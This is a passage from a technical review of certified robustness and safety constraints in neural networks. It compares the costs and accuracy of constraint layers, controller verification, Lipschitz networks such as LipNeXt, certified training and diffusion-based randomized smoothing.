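Min and Azizan's layer needs no iteration because it doesn't look for the nearest point. It sets the quantity in each violated constraint exactly to its limit and leaves the quantities in the satisfied constraints unchanged. In the example, y₁ stays at 3 and y₂ drops to 3. The result, (3, 3), is feasible after one step, though it lies 2 away from the raw output, compared with 1.58 for the nearest point. The formula requires the constraints to be linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than outputs. (A lower and an upper limit on the same quantity count as one.)

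A third constraint, such as y₂ ≥ 1, is therefore one too many for two outputs. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles any number of linear constraints by trying subsets of them. For each subset no larger than the number of outputs, the layer computes a point where those constraints are exactly at their limits. It then keeps the feasible point nearest to the raw output. The example has six such subsets. Leaving aside an adjustment that CAffNet learns in training, four of the six points are feasible, and the nearest is (3.5, 3.5). With m constraints there can be up to 2^m − 1 subsets.

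### What the correction costs

Both teams timed networks with and without their layers. The times below are for a whole test set. The network without the layer violated constraints in every task.

| Task | Layer | Time without layer | Time with layer | Result with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a curve that must avoid certain zones | HardNet | 0.14 ms | 0.88 ms | error falls from 1.85 to 0.16 |
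| Optimisation with 100 variables | HardNet | 0.32 ms | 6.69 ms | within 1.3% of a conventional solver |
| Steering around two obstacles | HardNet | 0.23 ms | 2.71 ms | driving cost 23% higher |
| Optimisation with 5 variables | CAffNet | 1.17 ms | 1,298 ms | within 1.8% of a conventional solver |
| Steering around three obstacles | CAffNet | 43 ms | 1,563 ms | driving cost about doubled |

The problem with 5 variables took far longer than the one with 100 because of its constraints. CAffNet treats each of its three equalities as two inequalities, which, with its five other inequalities, makes 11 constraints and 1,023 subsets of five or fewer to try. Doubling the numbers of constraints and outputs would raise the number of subsets to 1.7 million. A lighter version tries only the 473 subsets of one or five constraints, and took 714 milliseconds with the same results. HardNet took 1.76 milliseconds,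 but its guarantee did not apply because the problem has more constraints than outputs, and it violated 99.98% of the equalities.

The amount of computation HardNet itself needs also depends on the constraints. If 100 constraints have coefficients that change with the input, the layer has to invert a 100×100 matrix for every input. That takes roughly a million multiplications, about ten times as many as the small networks in these tests use, and doubling the number of constraints multiplies the work by eight. If the coefficients are fixed, the developer can compute the inverse once and store it.

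The layer works only on the output and the constraints, so its running time does not depend on the size of the network. The factor of 21 in the second row is large mainly because the network is tiny. The layer added 6.37 milliseconds, which would add about 6% to the running time of a network that took 100 milliseconds.

Iterative layers are slower on small problems but avoid searching subsets. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two simpler sets, one for the equalities and one for the ranges. It took 5.6 milliseconds to solve one problem with 100 variables and only 6.3 milliseconds for one with 1,000, because a graphics card does most of the work in parallel. Batches of 1,024 problems took 13 and 280 milliseconds, respectively. The equalities hold after every round, but the other constraints hold only approximately, and the team accepted violations of up to 0.001.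 Checking the final output against the constraints takes very little computation, so an operator can detect failures.

These networks often replace a conventional solver and can be much faster. IPOPT, a widely used solver, took 10 seconds on one nonconvex problem with 1,000 variables. But on an easier, convex problem with 100 variables, a solver that reused work from earlier problems took 0.6 milliseconds, about a ninth of Pinet's time.

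Curved constraints are harder to enforce. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) replaces each one with a straight-line approximation near the current output, takes a partial step and repeats. This provably reaches any desired tolerance, but only under certain regularity conditions. According to *DiffSlack* (2026), the overhead of enforcing nonlinear constraints can become prohibitive on large problems with many inequalities. *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) describes a faster method that learns a map from the feasible set to a simple shape. It gives up the guarantee to save time, and its outputs are only "highly likely to be feasible".

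### Whether the constraints reduce accuracy

Constraint layers don't have to make a network less accurate. Min and Azizan prove that if a type of network can approximate every continuous function, then with their layer added it can still approximate every continuous function that meets the constraints. In the curve-learning task, accuracy improved because the constraints supplied information that the data lacked. The training inputs ranged from −1.2 to 1.2, and the test inputs ranged from −2 to 2.

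The steering results show a loss, partly because a robot that must go around an obstacle takes a longer route than one that drives through it. Min and Azizan's robot had a driving cost of 519, compared with 422 for the network that ignored the safety limits and 948 for a conventional safe controller.

The results are this good only if training includes the layer. When Zhao and colleagues added their layer only after training the network, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. Including the layer made Min and Azizan's training take 1.4 to 17 times as long. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) adds that researchers understand little about how such training converges when the layer changes the output substantially.

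A constraint layer cannot certify that a classifier's prediction is stable, because stability depends on how the outputs for different inputs compare, and the layer works on one output at a time.

### Proving a controller safe before use

A controller's output affects its next input, so a command that is safe now can still lead to a crash later. Engineers want a guarantee about the system's whole path. They can get one by finding a function V that assigns a number to every state (the system's position, speed and so on) and changes in a predictable direction as the system moves.

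A Lyapunov function has its lowest value at the target state and falls at every step from any other state. Suppose a controller moves a cart from position x to 0.8x at each step. Then V = x² falls by 36% each time, which proves without simulation that the cart approaches zero from any starting point.

A barrier function V proves that a system stays out of unsafe states. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) gives conditions for proving this over a fixed number of steps. Suppose V is at most −1 at every permitted start and at least 2 in every unsafe state, and the system runs for 30 steps. If no step raises V by 0.1 or more, V stays below 2 throughout, so the system never enters an unsafe state during the run.

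For a complicated system, engineers can train a second network to serve as V. Training only makes the conditions hold at the states it samples, so a verifier then has to prove them for every state in the region. This is the same kind of problem as bounding a classifier, but the proof has to cover V, the controller and the physics together. If the physics is unknown, Rickard and colleagues learn V from recorded trajectories and bound the probability that V fails on a new trajectory.

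A controller can be safe throughout its operating region, so one proof can cover all later use. Once the proof is complete, the operator runs only the controller and doesn't need to evaluate V again, as long as the system starts in the region the proof covers and behaves as the model assumes. A classifier needs a separate certificate for each new photograph because its classes have to meet somewhere, and it cannot be stable where they meet.

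Designers can also enforce a barrier condition while the system runs. For a robot approaching a wall, the condition might be that its speed in metres per second never exceeds its distance from the wall in metres, so at 1 metre away it can move at no more than 1 metre per second. For many vehicles and robots, the condition is a linear constraint on the command, so a constraint layer can enforce it. Min and Azizan did this in their steering test. The conventional controller, which solved a small optimisation problem at every step, took 579 milliseconds, while theirs took 2.71 milliseconds.

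### Solving times in the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for software that verifies control systems. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks with neural controllers (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The tools used reachability analysis rather than Lyapunov or barrier functions. They enclosed all the states that the system could reach over a few seconds and checked whether the enclosure met the specification. This is also a proof in advance, so the tools' running times give an idea of how long such proofs take. The table shows results for three of the tools on the same hardware.

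| System | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, controller trained for robustness | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | undecided | no result | undecided |
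| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |

Systems with more state variables do not always take longer to verify. CORA verified the quadrotor in about half a minute but failed to verify the docking spacecraft, which has a third as many variables. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the spacecraft's nonlinear speed limit. Training can also matter more than size. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but CORA verified the one trained for robustness about 180 times faster.

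The number of dimensions matters most when a tool has to split the starting region. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting region into 1,024 pieces by cutting only four of its twelve dimensions. Cutting every dimension into eight would have produced 69 billion pieces. JuliaReach could prove the result only for a starting region one hundredth as wide in each of the six dimensions that vary.

All of these controllers are small, with no more than a thousand neurons. The proofs also cover only a limited period. The quadrotor proof covers the five seconds after take-off from a given region, whereas a Lyapunov function can cover unlimited time. JuliaReach's developers cut its running time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14 in a year, but the four tools settled essentially the same set of problems as in 2025.

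If a proof is valid for a whole flight, even the slowest proof in the table adds little computing time per decision. The quadrotor's controller acts ten times a second, so a proof that takes 3,466 seconds adds less than a millisecond per decision when spread over 100 hours of flying. Retraining the controller or changing the drone's weight would require a new proof.

### Networks that are easy to certify on paper

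How loose interval bounds are depends on how the network computes its function, so a designer can sometimes tighten them by rewriting the network. For the earlier two-neuron example, y = 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), intervals gave a lower bound of −1.5 instead of the true −0.5. The following network has three neurons and computes exactly the same function:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x + 0.5)) − 0.5.

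Here ReLU(x) and the second term are both at least 0, so intervals give the exact lower bound of −0.5 without splitting or a joint inequality. The upper bound is still loose, at 1 instead of 0.5.

In 2020, Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box of inputs are within that tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum on the box. So if an accurate and stable classifier exists, some network can match it and be certified in only two forward passes.

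The proof cuts the function's range into thin slices and builds each slice from "bumps", small pieces of network that are active only near one cell of a grid. Interval bounds are exact for any slice that lies clearly below or above the function's values on a box. Only the few slices near the function's minimum and maximum on the box contribute error, so errors do not add up across the network.

The grid grows too quickly with the number of inputs. With ten cells per input, a function of two inputs needs 100 cells and a function of five needs 100,000. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so it would need 10^3072 cells.

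A cleverer construction might use fewer cells, but it cannot be efficient for every function. Suppose a developer had a fast way to convert any network into one with nearly exact interval bounds. She could encode a logic puzzle in a network, convert it and read the answer from the bounds, so the conversion must be at least as hard as solving such puzzles. In 2022, Zi Wang, Aws Albarghouthi and colleagues made this argument precise by proving that, under standard assumptions, no efficient general construction exists, even when the developer starts with a robust network. They also extended the existence theorem to most common activation functions.

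The construction also requires the function's value everywhere, while a developer has only labelled examples. The theorem gives no reason to think that training would find the right weights. Certified training rewards tight interval bounds, but the networks that Melis and colleagues trained this way lost a good deal of clean accuracy. The theorem does rule out one explanation for such losses, namely that no network with tight interval bounds could represent a better classifier.

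### How the costs grow

| Design | Extra work before use | Extra work per input | Main source of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form constraint layer | longer training | one matrix formula | cube of the number of constraints, if they vary with the input |
| Subset search | longer training | one candidate per subset | exponential in the number of constraints and outputs |
| Iterative projection | longer training | repeated rounds | number of variables and constraints, and the tolerance |
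| Controller with a proof in advance | seconds to about an hour in ARCH-COMP | none | dimensions that need splitting, and the size of the controller |
| Explicit construction | building the network | interval bounds on a very large network | exponential in the number of inputs |

Network size affects these designs differently. A constraint layer does the same amount of work regardless of the size of the network in front of it, so its relative overhead shrinks as that network grows. For a controller, a larger network makes the proof harder but doesn't increase the extra work at run time. An explicitly constructed network has no ordinary counterpart to compare with, because it must be enormous to represent a function of many inputs at all.

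## Whether the accuracy lost to certification shrinks as networks grow

Lipschitz networks certify an image in one forward pass, so their efficiency gap consists mostly of lost accuracy. Certified training also lowers accuracy. Ordinary networks usually become more accurate as developers add parameters and training data. The accuracy loss would shrink with scale if certified networks improved faster than ordinary ones. For years there was little evidence on this, because most Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters and making them larger soon stopped helping.

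### A Lipschitz network with two billion parameters

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet. The networks represent each position in an image as a list of numbers called features, with up to 5,792 in the largest version. Each block multiplies the features by an orthogonal matrix, moves some of them to neighbouring positions, multiplies by another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the results. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so the network has L = 1.

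The network shifts features to neighbouring positions instead of using convolution. The team proves that a convolution with a separate kernel for each feature preserves all distances only if each kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the feature and possibly flips its sign, so the network applies shifts directly and learns the matrices instead. Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

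The optimiser keeps each matrix orthogonal, which normally requires computing a matrix exponential at every update. Large networks train with small updates, so the first three terms of the series, I + A + A²/2, are usually accurate enough. If an update rotates the features by 0.01 radians, this approximation stretches them by about one part in 800 million. These errors build up over many updates, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one after every epoch.

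On a machine with eight H100 graphics cards, the one-billion-parameter version took 8.9 minutes per epoch and the two-billion-parameter version took 17.8 minutes. BRONet, an earlier Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes, partly because it could not use a low-precision number format. The ImageNet results below list clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second, with a separate model trained for each radius.

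| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Radius 0.14 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | none listed |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | none listed |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8 points higher than LiResNet's, but still far below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached in 2019 using 100,000 noisy runs per image. At radius 0.14, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when both train only on ImageNet. When BRONet also trains on synthetic images from a diffusion model, the lead falls to half a point, and BRONet, though smaller, slightly outperforms the one-billion-parameter version of LipNeXt.

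An ordinary network reaches much higher accuracy with far fewer parameters. ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that influenced LipNeXt's design, reaches 84.3% with 198 million parameters after training on the same 1.3 million images. The larger LipNeXt has ten times as many parameters and is 27 percentage points less accurate. A LipNeXt certificate takes only one forward pass, but a pass through two billion parameters takes much more computation than a pass through a small network, so part of the efficiency gap now comes from the network's size.

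### What each doubling of the parameters adds

To measure the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained 32-layer networks on 400 ImageNet classes and varied only the width, or number of features. Multiplying the width by 1.41 doubles the number of parameters.

| Width | Parameters, roughly | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
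| 1,456 | 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling of network size adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. This improves on earlier Lipschitz networks. Clean accuracy rises faster, by 2.3 to 3.2 points per doubling, so the gap between clean and certified accuracy widens from 17.6 to 21.7 points. The larger networks cannot certify many of the images they newly classify correctly.

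At 1.8 points per doubling, reaching 50% certified accuracy would take about eleven more doublings, or roughly 2 trillion parameters. That estimate is doubtful because the table spans only a factor of 16 in size, and gains may slow in larger networks. On all 1,000 classes, going from one billion parameters to two added 1.3 points of certified accuracy at radius 1 and just 0.8 points of clean accuracy, well below the usual gain in the table. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that gains slow, but it is the only evidence beyond a billion parameters.

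Adding layers has already stopped improving certified accuracy. At width 2,048, going from 8 layers to 32 raised it from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 64 layers gave 26.9% and 128 layers gave 26.8%. A second comparison in the paper lists the 128-layer network at 28.9%. The two results appear to be for the same configuration, yet they differ by 2.1 points, which is more than any doubling in the table adds. A gain of a point or two could therefore be variation between training runs.

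### When extra data matters more than extra parameters

On CIFAR-10, larger Lipschitz networks run out of training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 of them, compared with ImageNet's 1.3 million.

| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| 256 million, with synthetic images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
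| 512 million, with synthetic images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Quadrupling the parameters without new data improved clean accuracy but reduced certified accuracy at the larger radius by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues report that even larger networks generally lost certified accuracy. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network learns wide margins on its training images that don't carry over to new ones. Adding synthetic images to the 256-million-parameter network raised certified accuracy at the larger radius by 11.6 points.

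The last row shows the best result for a certified network in these comparisons. Its clean accuracy of 92.7% almost equals the 92.95% of the ordinary ResNet-18 that Chiron and colleagues trained. However, a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and the certified network needed more than 40 times as many, plus the synthetic images. The best ordinary networks are much more accurate. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, uses a reference accuracy of 99.44% for CIFAR-10, which is an error rate of 0.56%, compared with 7.3% for the largest LipNeXt.

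### Accuracy without wide margins

A network with L = 1 can be accurate if its developer doesn't require certificates at a useful radius. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* with a layer that extends BCOP, an older construction that produces an ordinary kernel. Their layer combines a BCOP kernel with a kernel that is orthogonal when a convolution skips positions, which most modern networks do to shrink the image. Because the layer combines the kernels themselves, it runs only a single ordinary convolution once built.

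The extra computation is small. On a ResNet-34 with full-size photographs, training took 1.75 times as long as for an unconstrained network with batches of 128 images, and 1.13 times as long with batches of 512. Inference took 2% longer with the larger batch. Two of the constructions that Prach and colleagues compared were much slower in the same test with batches of 128. Skew-orthogonal convolutions took 4.9 times as long as an unconstrained network in training and 8.6 times as long at inference, while Cayley layers took 4.3 times as long in training and 4.9 times as long at inference.

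The team trained one network for accuracy and another for certificates on each dataset, changing the settings of the loss.

| Dataset | Trained for | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 2.3 million | 91.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | certificates | 41.3 million | 74.0% | 64.3% |
| ImageNet | accuracy | 53.1 million | 68.2% | 0% |
| ImageNet | certificates | 53.1 million | 42.1% | 26.3% |

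With L = 1, a certificate at radius 0.14 requires a margin of 0.2. The accurate networks usually rank the right class first, but by a margin smaller than 0.2. Chiron and colleagues produced the same trade-off by multiplying the scores by a large number inside the loss, which encourages small margins as raising L does.

The CIFAR-10 network trained for certificates is eighteen times as large as the other, so size can't explain its lower accuracy. The ImageNet pair is a cleaner comparison because the two networks have the same number of parameters and similar architectures. Requiring wide margins lowered clean accuracy in that pair by 26 points. The sensitivity limit therefore accounts for only part of the accuracy lost in Lipschitz networks.

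The experiments also help separate the effects of size and data. The original BCOP network had 2.6 million parameters and a certified accuracy of 58.2% on CIFAR-10. A network 16 times larger with the new layer gained about 6 points. The training recipe from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, which adds synthetic images, raised certified accuracy by another 10.7 points, to 75.0%, with almost no extra parameters. According to Boissin and colleagues, that recipe used 4.5 million images, 90 times as many as CIFAR-10's training set.

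### Language models

Transformers show a much steeper trade-off. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, 2025) changed the attention formula, removed layer normalization and limited how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They trained a 145-million-parameter transformer to predict the next token of internet text. An ordinary version, already tuned for fast training, predicted 39.4% of tokens correctly.

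When each matrix could stretch its input by a factor of at most 1, the transformer had a Lipschitz bound of 10 and an accuracy of 21.2%. Raising the limit to 8 increased accuracy to 36.5%, but the bound rose to 10^110. The transformer matched the ordinary model, at 39.5%, only with a limit of 16, a bound of 10^264 and four times as much training text. A bound that large is useless for certification, because if the top score led the second by 1, the certified radius would be roughly 10^−264.

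The bound grows so quickly because the layers' constants multiply, and the limit on the values entering attention also rises with each layer. The true Lipschitz constant could be far smaller. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the transformer was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one, which suggests that it operates far from the worst case. But a certificate can't use a smaller constant until someone proves a tighter bound.

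A smaller transformer, with about two million parameters and a bound below 2, lost little or no accuracy. It predicted the text of Shakespeare with a lower loss than a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. Here the accuracy lost to certification grew with scale, but the larger network was trained on internet text, which is much more varied than Shakespeare, so size may not be the cause. Even a bound of 10 would give limited protection in practice, since someone attacking a language model can replace whole words, which is a large change to the input.

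### The argument that robustness itself needs size

One explanation for these losses has nothing to do with proofs. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network needs many more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than to fit it at all. If n is the number of training examples, d the dimension of the data and p the number of parameters, any network that fits noisy labels better than the noise should allow has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

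L ≥ √(nd/p),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the network fits the noise. Distances are scaled so that typical inputs are about 1 apart.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L and n random labels, each either 1 or −1. The theorem assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which a function with small L takes nearly the same value at almost every input. Such a function cannot be near 1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others, so the chance that it fits all n labels is tiny, around exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent only about e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

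For 50,000 images of dimension 100, nd is five million. A network with 50,000 parameters could fit the labels, but its L would be at least 10, whereas five million parameters would allow an L of about 1. The law is close to the best possible, because Bubeck and Sellke also give a simple formula with n(d + 1) parameters that fits the data with a small L.

Applying the law to photographs requires an estimate of d, the effective dimension, which is much lower than the number of pixels because pixels in real images depend on one another. Bubeck and Sellke guess that it is a couple of orders of magnitude lower for ImageNet and arrive at 10 to 100 billion parameters for a good robust model, an estimate they call highly speculative. They assume the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images. For the standard benchmark of 1.3 million images, the same reasoning gives 1 to 10 billion parameters,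 and LipNeXt is already in that range. If the effective dimension is about 40, as one study they cite estimates, some 50 million parameters would be enough, so developers can't use the law to determine whether LipNeXt is still too small.

CIFAR-10 allows a firmer test because nd is at most 154 million, even counting all 3,072 values in each image as dimensions. The largest LipNeXt has 256 million parameters, so, ignoring constant factors, the law doesn't rule out a smooth fit to the training data. Yet without synthetic images, it certified fewer pictures at radius 0.42 than the 64-million-parameter version, so a shortage of parameters probably doesn't explain its remaining shortfall. The law doesn't explain the improvement from synthetic images either, because it covers how well a network fits its training data, not how well it handles new images. Under the law, fitting more images smoothly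 would take more parameters.

The original law of robustness covers a single output, while a classifier has one for each class. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) proves a version for K outputs in which the lower limit on L is smaller by a factor of √K, about 32 for 1,000 classes, unless the label noise is independent of the input. The paper also lists earlier results that weaken the case for larger networks. Without the isoperimetry assumption, the best comparable law is √(n/p), which doesn't include the dimension. And one type of simple network never becomes robust, however many parameters are added, so having enough parameters for the law doesn't guarantee robustness.

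The law applies to every network with a small Lipschitz constant, whether or not anyone can prove that the constant is small. It could explain a loss of accuracy that certified networks share with other smooth networks, but not why a certified network would be less accurate than an equally robust one without certificates. Comparing the accuracy of those two networks measures how much is lost by requiring a proof of robustness.

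### Training the same network three ways

The best evidence of this kind concerns attacks that can change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount ε. Adversarial training minimises the loss on attacked inputs, which can underestimate the worst-case loss because the attack may miss the most damaging change. Interval training, the simplest form of certified training, minimises an upper limit computed from interval bounds, which overestimates the worst-case loss.

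Many newer methods aim between the two. One of them, MTL-IBP, trains on the weighted average

(1 − τ) × attack loss + τ × interval loss.

If the attack loss is 0.7, the interval loss is 5 and τ is 0.1, the weighted average is 1.13. The true worst-case loss lies between 0.7 and 5, so the average may underestimate it. This doesn't affect the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the network after training. Another method, SABR, calculates interval bounds only for a small box around the worst input that the attack found.

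Interval bounds are the loosest available but the most effective for training. Training on tighter bounds, such as those from linear relaxations, often gives worse networks. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) attributes this to a loss that is hard to minimise because it changes abruptly as the weights change.

Mao's team trained one convolutional architecture with each of the main methods, tuning every method and using the same verifier throughout. They found that some reported progress came from poorly tuned baselines. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, the best new method had appeared to reduce certified error (the share of images not certified) by 8.15% relative to interval training, but the reduction was 2.48% when both were tuned equally. The table shows clean accuracy after standard training, adversarial training and MTL-IBP, and the certified accuracy of the MTL-IBP network.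 Tiny ImageNet is a benchmark of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Benchmark and ε | Standard | Adversarial | MTL-IBP | MTL-IBP, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.74% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 35.97% | 27.73% |

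On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12.6 points, and certified training lowered it by a further 24.4. At 2/255, the drops were 2.6 and 9.9 points. The step from adversarial to certified training therefore accounted for between two thirds and four fifths of the total loss on CIFAR-10, and about nine tenths on Tiny ImageNet.

The certified networks had lower clean accuracy without being noticeably more robust to attack. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 35.93% of images and the MTL-IBP network on 36.02%. At 2/255, adversarial training did better, with 72.41% against 67.69%. A stronger attack might lower the figures for adversarial training, since those networks have no certificates, and robustness would then account for more of the lost accuracy. But the attacks used were already strong, and a better one seems unlikely to explain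 all of a 24-point difference in clean accuracy.

Most of the accuracy lost to certification is lost in training, and very little is due to the verifier. For MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was only 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points below accuracy under attack. Interval training tightens its bounds partly by switching neurons off, so the network uses less of its capacity. On CIFAR-10 at large ε, Mao and colleagues found this in every certified training method they tested. Interval bounds also loosen exponentially with depth, which makes deep networks hard to train this way, so some researchers recommend wider networks instead.

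The different methods also tend to fail on the same images. At ε = 0.3, six certifiably trained networks all failed to certify a correct answer for the same 452 of 10,000 handwritten digits. If the networks had failed independently, almost no digits would have been missed by all six. Choosing another existing method would therefore do little for those 452.

### Comparisons with larger robust networks

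Networks without certificates have become much more robust as developers have used larger architectures and more data. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) covers ten of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 entries, the strongest of which had a robust accuracy of 70.69% at a radius of 8/255. That is twice the best certified accuracy in CTBENCH at the same radius.

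Only a small part of this difference comes directly from requiring a proof. When Mao and colleagues used the best adversarial training method on their own small network, it withstood attacks on 42.48% of images, only 7 points more than MTL-IBP certified. The other 28 points come from differences between leaderboard entries, such as architecture, training recipe and extra data. It is uncertain whether certified training could gain as much from these. If interval bounds prevent a developer from using a deep network, requiring a proof still indirectly causes the lower accuracy.

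On ImageNet, *VanillaBench* includes an adversarially robust transformer, MeanSparse Swin-L, that reaches 78.80% accuracy on clean images and 62.12% under attack. The attacker may change every pixel value by up to 4/255, for a total Euclidean distance of up to 6.1. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 22 points lower, and its certificates cover changes up to a distance of 0.14. Some of those changes fall outside the first attack, because a change of length 0.14 can alter a single pixel value by 36/255. Even so, it is hard to argue that robustness alone requires losing as much accuracy as LipNeXt does.

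These comparisons show that certification causes an extra loss of accuracy at particular network sizes. Testing whether that loss shrinks as networks grow would require comparing ordinary, adversarially trained and certified networks at several sizes on the same data. LipNeXt's scaling table covers five widths but includes no uncertified networks. CTBENCH compares all three kinds of training, but its main results use a single small architecture.

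## Whether ordinary models improve as fast as certified ones

Certified and ordinary models both need less computation each year. Faster chips help both, and larger datasets and better training methods tend to as well. Certification can therefore improve quickly without narrowing the efficiency gap, which shrinks only with gains specific to certification and grows with gains specific to ordinary models.

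### A model of the cost ratio

Let k be the computation a certified model needs divided by the computation an ordinary model needs for the same accuracy. Suppose that in one year, shared gains divide both amounts by g. Gains specific to certification divide the certified model's computation by a further factor s, and gains specific to ordinary models divide theirs by u. The shared factor g cancels, which leaves

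k(next year) = k(this year) × u / s.

As an invented example, suppose k starts at 2,000 and s = 2. If u = 1, the ratio halves every year and reaches parity (k = 1) after about 11 years. If u = 1.5, it falls by only a quarter each year, and parity takes about 26 years. If u = 2, it stays at 2,000 indefinitely. Modest progress specific to ordinary models can therefore more than double the time to parity.

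The formula has limits. Certifying a radius of 3σ with smoothing takes at least 5,100 runs at the usual confidence, so better base models can't reduce k below 5,100. For some certified networks, k is undefined because no known amount of computation brings them to an ordinary network's accuracy. Whether both kinds of network share an advance depends on how the certificate works.

### What smoothing inherits from ordinary models

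Smoothing can use any classifier, so in principle it benefits whenever classifiers improve, but ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) overcame this problem in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by combining two published models without retraining either. A diffusion model, built to generate images, removed the noise from each noisy copy of the image, and an ordinary classifier then labelled the result.

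A diffusion model learns to recover an image x from mixtures of the form √a × x + √(1 − a) × noise, for many values of a. A smoothing copy has the form x + σ × noise. Multiplying the copy by √a turns it into such a mixture if a = 1/(1 + σ²), so σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's pixel scale corresponds to a = 0.8. The team ran the diffusion model only once per copy. Image generators normally run it hundreds of times, but each step adds fresh noise and can introduce details that were not in the photograph.

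On ImageNet, the denoising method certified 71.1% of images correctly at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. At radius 3, it certified only 13.1%, while the best specially trained network reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the denoiser fills very noisy images with features of the wrong class.

Much of the improvement came from research unrelated to certification. When the team trained a denoiser on a single noise level, as earlier certification work had done, a classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of the denoised CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5. With a standard diffusion model, trained on a wide range of noise levels, it correctly labelled 72.3%.

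In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) later ran the same method with a smaller classifier, which makes it possible to see what a better classifier adds.

| Classifier | Accuracy without smoothing | Clean accuracy with smoothing | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transformer | 81.35% | 76.2% | 61.0% | 41.4% |
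| BEiT large, 305 million parameters | 88.6% | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% |

The larger, better classifier raised every figure, and certified accuracy rose the most. Smoothing lowered clean accuracy by similar amounts, 5.2 points with the smaller classifier and 5.8 with the larger one. The teams tested on different samples of 500 and 1,000 images, so differences of a point or two mean little. At these radii, smoothed models seem to gain accuracy about as fast as ordinary ones.

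The certified method still took more than 10,000 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction. Both experiments used 10,000 noisy copies of each image, and every copy had to pass through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters as well as the classifier.

### Later versions of the same method

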